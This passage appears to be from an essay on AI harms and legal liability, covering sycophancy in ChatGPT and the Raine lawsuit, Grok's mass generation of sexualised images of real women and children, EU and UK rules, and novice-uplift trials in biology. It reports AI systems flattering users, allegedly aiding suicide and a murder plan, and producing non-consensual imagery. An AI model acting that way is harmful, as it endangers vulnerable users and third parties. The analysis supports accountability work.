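The family alleges that GPT-4o was dangerous partly because it was sycophantic, and that it validated Adam's despair when it should have challenged it. This allegation must be about an earlier version of GPT-4o than the update OpenAI withdrew in late April 2025 for excessive flattery, because that update came out about two weeks after his death.

That is plausible, because sycophancy comes from an ordinary part of training. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better, then train a reward model to predict their choices. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred in such comparisons. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

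A slight preference among the raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose that they choose a flattering answer over a candid one 55% of the time. In the usual formula, the flattering answer's reward is then higher by

*d* = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.2

A setting called *β* limits how far further training can move the model from its original behaviour. If the model began by giving the two answers equally often, in theory it ends up giving the flattering one with probability

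1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*/*β*))

This is 88% with *β* at 0.1 and 98% with *β* at 0.05, which lets the training change the model more. This can happen even if no one at the company wants a model that flatters, though the company does set *β*.

Experiments suggest that flattery changes how people behave. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' conduct about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers more highly and were more inclined to use the model again. Users' ratings are therefore a poor safeguard against sycophancy.

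Evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

None of these experiments involved suicidal people, and no ethics board would let researchers assign a flattering chatbot to someone in a crisis. The experiments support the claim that sycophancy is a property of the product and affects its users. Whether it affected Adam as his parents believe has to be judged from the transcripts.

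### Was a safer design feasible?

The Raines propose that ChatGPT end any conversation about suicide and refer the user to help. They argue that this was plainly feasible because OpenAI had ChatGPT firmly refuse requests for copyrighted material.

Making ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide is technically easy, but it might not be safer. Studies have found that asking people about suicidal thoughts doesn't make them more likely to act on them, and someone who confides in a chatbot at night may have nobody else to talk to. If ChatGPT ends the conversation, some users will call a hotline, while others will feel rejected or look for a website with fewer safeguards. So there is a respectable reason for OpenAI's instruction to keep talking. A jury weighing risks against benefits would have to consider everyone in a crisis who uses ChatGPT, not only Adam.

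The family's case is stronger against a design that keeps talking and also gives practical help with suicide. The system could instead keep listening, refuse that help whatever reason the user gives, and respond more firmly as warning signs accumulate. These changes would take nothing away from a user who wants comfort.

How firmly a company should respond to an alarm depends on the number of false alarms. By OpenAI's estimate, 1,500 of every million weekly users show signs of planning suicide. A detector that correctly classified 99.8% of users with these signs and 99.8% of those without would find 1,497 of the 1,500 and wrongly flag 1,997 others, so more than half of its alarms would be false. That is acceptable if an alarm only displays a hotline number, but not if it sends the police to someone's home. Hundreds of flags on one account over several months are much better evidence than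 a single flag, and the family alleges that OpenAI had them.

After the lawsuit, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a teenager may be in distress. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm, compared with 77% for the version it had released that August. Courts usually keep evidence of later improvements from the jury so that companies aren't punished for fixing things, but California allows it in strict liability cases. The evidence could help the Raines show that a safer design was possible, although OpenAI may answer that it did not yet know how to build these features when Adam was using ChatGPT.

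### Causation

The maker of a badly designed product is liable only if the defect was a substantial factor in the harm. Courts long treated suicide as a free act that breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. They have made exceptions, for example where the defendant caused the mental state that led to the suicide or had taken responsibility for the person's care.

One California precedent favours OpenAI. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who had killed himself sued the pastors who counselled him. The state's supreme court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent a suicide or refer the person to a professional. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot should not have a greater duty than a pastor. But nobody in that case was accused of giving the young man practical help in killing himself, or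 of selling a defective product.

A defendant who damages an already weak heart is still responsible for the damage, and in the same way Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not rule out liability. They do make it harder to know what would have happened otherwise. In *Larsen*, engineers could estimate how much of the injury came from the steering column and how much Larsen would have suffered anyway, but a death can't be divided like that. The jury would have to decide whether Adam would probably have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently, and two experts who have read the same transcripts may honestly disagree.

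### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products, and OpenAI's lawyers can argue that the sentences ChatGPT sent Adam are not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had consulted an encyclopedia of mushrooms, then picked and eaten poisonous ones, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that strict liability covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it, partly because authors might otherwise be afraid to write. The court also remarked that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might count as a product.

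A chatbot's memory, age checks and handling of long conversations work like the parts of a machine, but its answers are like the text of a book.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Hers was the first court to consider whether a chatbot app is a product, and she treated it as one for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

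Sycophancy doesn't fit neatly into either of Conway's categories. Training builds it into every copy of the model, like a weak brake, but users encounter it only in the words of the model's replies. Most of the Raines' claims fit within product law if courts treat a trained tendency as design, but few do if courts look at each sentence separately. The better view is that a tendency measurable across thousands of conversations is part of the design, because nobody at OpenAI chose ChatGPT's sentences, whereas the encyclopedia's author chose each of the book's.

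The Garcia case will not resolve the point, because Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. Conway's ruling decided only that the claims could proceed, and it doesn't bind judges in California.

In its answer, OpenAI also invokes *Section 230*, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Courts cannot treat an online service as the publisher of information provided by "another information content provider", so a person libelled on a social network usually has to sue whoever wrote the post.

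*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) shows one limit on this protection. Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at over 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving, because many users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Section 230 did not apply, because the parents were suing Snap for designing the filter, not for publishing anyone's message. The claim could proceed even though the driver had broken the law and ignored the obvious danger. The court did not decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash.

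OpenAI's position is weaker than Snap's in one respect, because ChatGPT writes its own messages while Snapchat mostly carries messages written by its users. Section 230 counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, which seems to describe a company whose model composed the reply. OpenAI could argue that the model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's request. The politicians who wrote the law, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have said that it does not protect generative AI, although their opinion today doesn't bind a court.

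### The cases that followed

In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits in California, alleging that OpenAI had rushed the release of GPT-4o, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). Four of the cases concern users who died. In the other three, the users survived and say that ChatGPT harmed them psychologically.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined 12 cases, including Raine, into a single proceeding (JCCP 5431) in February 2026. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused most activity, including arguments about whether the complaints state a valid claim, until a judge took charge of the whole group. A court would probably first decide whether ChatGPT is a product when it considers those arguments. No court appears to have ruled on that question by early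 December 2026.

Terms of use offer little protection to people who never agreed to them, as one of the 12 cases shows. First County Bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him. Adams had not misused ChatGPT, whatever her son did wrong in using it.

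A suit from November 2026 involves both delusion and malice. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, a woman in North Carolina allegedly came to believe through ChatGPT that her husband was abusive, and then received a "personalized plan" for murdering him. Asking for such a plan is malicious misuse. But if the chatbot fed the belief that gave her a motive, her wish to do harm came partly from the product, unlike that of someone who attacks with a hammer.

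OpenAI's misuse argument is strongest in a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people. In September 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI could certainly foresee that some user among hundreds of millions would plan a murder, but that alone doesn't put it at fault, any more than it would a knife maker. Much depends on what this user typed. California requires a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person to take reasonable steps to protect them, but a therapist sees one patient at a time, and other states don't have to follow California. If the messages looked like ordinary questions about guns and a campus, a reasonable company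 might have seen no warning signs.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. The eight states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer-protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also complain about AI agents that hacked other companies. The states want fines, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, and some want limits on self-improving models, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

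These suits avoid several of the problems in Raine. A state suing over deception generally has to prove that the company misled consumers, not that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. Misuse is also a weak defence to a deception claim, because a parent who let a child use ChatGPT after OpenAI described it as safe has not misused it by relying on that description.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. Many of the alleged incidents may have happened before it introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and Fortune reports that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

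Lawyers from Tech Justice Law (2026) and other firms filed four more private suits in San Francisco on the same day as the states, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law expects these suits to become part of the coordinated proceeding.

### The European Union's new rules

In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The directive replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. Victims don't have to prove negligence, and harm to mental health counts if doctors recognise the condition.

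A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for, and its ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The preamble also mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children. A company can't exclude its liability by contract, though a court may reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault. Under these rules, OpenAI's argument from its terms of use would fail, and its argument from Adam's own conduct could at most reduce the compensation, unless his fault was very serious.

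The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A judge can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a claimant may only have to show that this is likely. The Raines have no such presumption in California, although *Barker* puts a burden on the manufacturer once they have proved causation.

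European courts will still face their own version of the mushroom case. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice heard a claim from a woman who had a toxic reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes. The court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The directive covers software but not information, and it doesn't state which rule applies when a chatbot, which is software, gives the same advice.

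## Grok's image editor and misuse at scale

In the first days of 2026, users of the social network X repeatedly asked Grok to undress photographs of real people. These users got what they intended, unlike the lawyers who trusted invented citations, so Mathew Ingram's comparison with a hammer should fit this case better than the earlier ones. Unlike Adam Raine or the patients in the Oxford trial, the victims had not been using the AI system involved, so they could not have protected themselves by reading a warning or checking an answer.

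### From launch to restriction

On 29 December 2025, X added a one-click feature for editing images with Grok. Users could also write a request to Grok's public account, which posted the altered picture publicly. Many asked Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some made the same requests for photographs of children.

Elon Musk joined in on 31 December, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). He shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. On 5 January, one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised picture of herself. The next day, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

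As reports spread that some pictures showed children, Musk said people who used Grok in this way would "suffer consequences", according to Techdirt. His statement put the responsibility on users, but the company soon changed the product too. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 9 January, though Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Neither restriction applied to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

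### How many images, and of what?

On 22 January, two organisations published estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had put on X. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of images and scaled up the result. The New York Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to identify which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

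| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January (11 days) | 31 December to 8 January (nine days) |
| Images Grok posted | about 4.6 million | more than 4.4 million |
| Images classified | 20,000 | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January |
| People counted | men, women and children | women |
| Share sexualised | 65% | at least 41% |
| Estimated total | about 3 million | at least 1.8 million |

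The totals differ partly because the newspaper counted only women, covered two fewer days and set out to be conservative.

A sample of 20,000 images is large enough to estimate the main figure. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised and that 101 of those appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 posted ones. If the sample was random, chance would usually shift the estimated total of 3 million by no more than about 30,000 either way.

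The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on only 101 images. Multiplying by 231 gives about 23,000, but chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter more, because it is hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19. If one in every 500 sexualised adults were misclassified as a child, that would account for about 26 of the 101. Some children may also have been classified as adults because they looked older.

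The Center for Countering Digital Hate also used "sexualised" broadly, for any picture of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, an edited holiday photograph of someone who was already wearing a swimsuit, or such a picture of a woman who doesn't exist. A finished image doesn't show whether anyone consented to it.

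Not every non-consensual image is illegal. A man who uses Grok to put a colleague in a bikini humiliates her, but many laws on sexual images cover only nudity or sexual acts. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 pictures of children as child sexual abuse material, but the original estimate was of sexualised images, and some of those may not meet the legal definition of such material.

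In another respect the estimates are too low, because they leave out everything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. They also don't measure how many people were harmed, since one woman might appear in a single picture or in hundreds.

Other counts support this. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over one day. Even if only a tenth of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed real women who had not consented, that would be 180,000 in nine days. The case for treating this as misuse on a huge scale therefore holds whichever estimate is right.

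### What the design contributed

DogeDesigner compared Grok to a pen on the grounds that a pen doesn't decide what to write. But Grok's design removed two obstacles that someone trying to humiliate a neighbour with a pen would face, which are the need to be able to draw and the need to show people the drawing.

The editing feature let users alter a photograph with a click or a short sentence, without any editing skill. Because it was built into X, where people post photographs of themselves, users could request an alteration on the spot. With a separate undressing tool, they would have had to find the tool, save the photograph and upload it.

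Automatic posting probably did the most to make this case unusual. Someone who forges a picture normally has to decide separately whether to publish it, and may hesitate. Grok's account published the result by default, where the victim and her followers could see it. Each post also showed other users that Grok would make such pictures. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the New York Times that earlier undressing tools "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" that Grok had.

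Stronger safeguards could have made up for much of this. Vergnolle, citing reports of internal documents, writes that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The pictures prove that the safeguards were bad, though the team's size alone does not. Grok's account carried out these requests in public for more than a week.

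In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it had deliberately given Grok weaker safeguards to attract users and had misled consumers about safety. Oregon's attorney general called the missing protections "a feature, not a bug" (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). X replied with a long statement about protecting children. No court has ruled on the allegations, but X might be liable for a bad design even if nobody proves that motive.

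It is hard to argue that nobody could have expected the misuse. People had been using AI to undress photographs for years, and by 31 December X's owner was sharing bikini pictures himself. X restricted Grok's image editor more than a week later.

### What the changes in volume show

Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold increase. People who wished to humiliate women could now do so more easily, and more of them knew it. It is very unlikely that the number of people with that wish rose fourteenfold over New Year.

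The two published totals allow a rough guess at how much the new feature and the publicity each mattered. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's total is 120,000 to 220,000 images higher than the New York Times's, and its period includes 29 and 30 December, which the Times's nine days do not. If both counted in the same way, Grok posted some 60,000 to 110,000 images a day on those two days, just after the feature launched, compared with 13,000 to 27,000 a day in the week before. After Musk's posts, the average was about 490,000 a day. The feature seems to have multiplied the volume several times, and the publicity seems to have multiplied it again, though users copying each other would probably have caused some of the later growth anyway.

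The limit to paying users is a second test. Conger and colleagues report that it significantly reduced the number of images. The change did not alter what Grok's users wanted, but most of them now had to pay and give their payment details. This suggests that many of the images came from people who would make them only if it was free, and perhaps anonymous.

The payment rule may not explain the whole fall. By then the joke was more than a week old, governments were investigating and Musk had threatened users with consequences, which may have put people off. Some may have moved to Grok's app, where nobody outside the company could count their pictures. The figures also cover all of Grok's images, so part of the fall consists of harmless edits that the rule blocked. About 35% of the images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were not sexualised.

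The restriction X introduced on 14 January, 16 days after launching the feature, was better targeted and is the best evidence about the design. Afterwards Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis, which shows that X could block a common form of the abuse without switching off the editor. A filter for requests to undress people is an obvious thing to want in a photo editor, though X might say that it needed to see the misuse before it could build the right one.

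The remedy was incomplete. Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. According to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026), a September report from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok continued to generate banned content. These reports don't give a rate comparable with January's, so they show that the safeguards sometimes failed but not how often.

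### Other tools and prosecution

X's defenders can reply that blocking Grok only sends forgers to other tools, and this is true of some forgers. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that the problem on X goes much further than Grok, and quotes an advertisement there in which readers are asked whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. A man determined to make a nude image of a particular woman can follow such an advertisement to another tool.

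But this reply holds only if most of Grok's users were that determined, which the numbers make doubtful. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for forged sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok produced 190 sexualised images a minute, so it passed 43,000 in under four hours. The forum's videos were usually far more explicit than a picture of someone in a bikini, so the comparison is partly unfair. Still, the other tools were available throughout December and had not produced anything like this on X.

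The other reply is that the police can pursue offenders, and they have. Techdirt reports that several people have been arrested for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them to the American clearing house for such cases. In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users over such material. Public posting helps with enforcement because it leaves a record of who asked for what, which a private undressing app may not.

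Prosecution works best when there are few offenders. If 1% of the estimated 3 million images broke a criminal law, investigators would have 30,000 images to trace from 11 days on one website, many of them requested by people in other countries. Punishment also comes after the harm. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sampled images of children were still publicly accessible in posts on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X removed a post, the image stayed available to anyone with its direct address.

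So Musk was right that the users deserved consequences. But threatening to punish them was a poor substitute for a filter, which could stop a picture before anyone saw it. From mid-January, X used both a filter and the threat of punishment.

### Foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

OpenAI cited misuse in the Raine case to avoid liability, but the EU's AI Act requires makers to plan for *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. The Act defines this as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A company therefore can't escape its duties by describing its product's purpose narrowly.

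This definition had little practical effect on Grok's editor when it launched. The Act's duty to assess foreseeable misuse applied mainly to *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets credit, and a photo editor on a social network isn't obviously one of them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), an annotated copy of the text, shows that the Act also exempts people using AI for purely personal purposes from its duties on users. Their conduct is a matter for criminal law. In January 2026 European regulators therefore turned to laws about platforms.

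### The platform investigations

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify, assess and reduce the risks that their services create. Compliance depends on whether the platform took adequate precautions, so a user's guilt does not excuse the platform. The European Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok on 26 January 2026 and had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle's article appeared.

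Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it, though X could argue that Grok is a separate product from a separate company. If the Commission disagrees with Vergnolle, a platform could leave its riskiest feature out of its risk assessment by assigning it to a sister company.

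The Commission has already fined X under the same law, but for conduct unrelated to Grok's images. It imposed the €120 million fine in December 2025, before the editing feature existed, and accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened its own investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it and remove it swiftly. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed the case to these duties on 14 October. For now, it has dropped the part about protecting children from pornography, after X fixed a fault in its age checks that was not directly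 related to the Grok reports. Ofcom has not yet found that X broke the law. If it does, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The British law also has a gap that depends on the product's design. It covers pictures that users share with each other, but generally not pictures that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it therefore could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service had created illegal images. Ofcom's power to act on the same picture from the same model would depend on whether the user had asked for it on X or in the standalone app.

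Two other British measures partly fill the gap, one aimed at the companies and the other at users. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February, including whether they built in appropriate safeguards against harmful images. Since 6 February it has also been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. Sharing such an image was already illegal.

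### The EU's ban on undressing tools

The EU closed part of the gap in its own law by adding a ban to the AI Act. It adopted the amendment on 8 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

The agreed text of the ban, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), covers two kinds of AI system. One is a tool intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The other is a general tool, like Grok, for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose maker has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Because the outcome must be reproducible, one chance image among millions would not make a system illegal.

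The preamble lists possible precautions, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The maker also has to plan for users who try to get round the safeguards without making significant technical changes, and to correct misuse that it observes or that people report. For open-weight models, which corrections are reasonable depends on how the developer released them. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026).

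This is a sensible way to divide responsibility. A company doesn't break the ban merely because somebody misuses its product, and it can cite good safeguards in its defense. But a company that releases an image editor without safeguards can no longer blame the user who typed the request.

For adults, however, the ban covers only realistic pictures that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the preamble expressly excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of the images in the January estimates showed women in bikinis or underwear. If Grok flooded X with the same pictures again, a large share would fall outside the new ban, and the Commission would have to rely on the Digital Services Act, under which it has yet to decide the first case. The narrow scope is meant to avoid banning, for example, apps for trying on swimwear and art that doesn't realistically depict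 an identifiable person.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had finished enforcing its existing ones. The first days of the ban give that view some support. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU. Draft guidelines on the ban are open for consultation until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. Those companies are easier to find than the people who run undressing websites, and removing an app from a store makes it harder for the store's users to get.

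## Novices seeking dangerous expertise

Grok's image editor let users humiliate strangers without any skill. Governments and AI companies fear that language models could also give novices the expertise for much worse acts, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. Anyone who attempts these things is guilty whatever the model contributed. The dispute is about how much the model contributes, and therefore how many more people could do serious harm with its help.

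### What uplift means

Researchers call the model's contribution *uplift*. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it as a change in human performance that is attributable to AI access. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to a group that gets a model or a control group that gets only what it would otherwise have, usually the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Without a control group, a model would look dangerous even if it only repeated a textbook available in every library.

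Besides giving uplift to each person who attempts an attack, a model can lead more people to try. Suppose that 500 people a year seriously attempt an attack, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of success without a model. On average, one attack succeeds every 20 years. If a model multiplies each person's chance by 1.4, one succeeds about every 14 years. If the model also doubles the number of people who try, one succeeds about every seven years. Uplift trials can't measure this increase in attempts, because researchers recruit the participants and pay them to try. The case of Grok's image editor suggests that the increase can be large.

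### A laboratory trial and a computer-based study

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, without being given a protocol or told which materials to use. The researchers let 76 of them use the internet without AI, and let the other 77 also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

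Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The difference was not statistically significant.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use LLMs got over 17% of the answers right, while those with only the internet got about 5%. Experts also attempted four of the sets, and novices with LLMs did better than the experts on three of them.

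| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Setting | laboratory | computer |
| Main models | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 |
| Success with internet only | 6.6% | about 5% |
| Success with models | 5.2% | over 17% |
| Effect | 0.79 times the success rate | 4.16 times the odds of a right answer |
| 95% interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

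Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. That is still a large gain, and the interval rules out chance as the explanation.

### Why the results differ

The two studies used models of the same generation, so better models can't explain the gap. Part of the explanation is that the laboratory trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, but only four or five people in each group did, so luck could greatly affect the result. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval in the table is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate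 by three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-survival task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial makes a fourfold gain in the laboratory unlikely for models of that generation, but it does not show that they are useless to novices.

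Physical work also needs skills that are hard to learn from text, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Biologists call this *tacit knowledge*. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Many people took the trial as evidence that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public from novices with chatbots.

A later analysis weakens that reading. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' notebooks and conversations for a task that required choosing the right genetic material from a list and then assembling it by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them finished the task. But many had ordered several items, and the notebooks showed that only 29 used the right material and the right method in their last attempt. The success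 rate for the manual work may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Much of the failure came from a step that anyone can do on a computer, where the models often gave wrong advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. If so, a new trial would probably find more uplift than the old one. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a dangerous virus. But a model's accuracy doesn't guarantee that a novice using it will succeed, as the Oxford medical trial showed. In the computer-based study, too, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the models got 49% and the novices using them got 25%.

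Other biologists doubt that inexperience ever did much to prevent misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also took part in the computer-based study and the reanalysis.

Even so, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and had a researcher working on the laboratory trial, reports that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do.

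A large uplift in a trial would not increase the danger in the same proportion, because an attacker faces obstacles that the trial leaves out, such as getting materials and escaping notice. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

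### What banned users were doing

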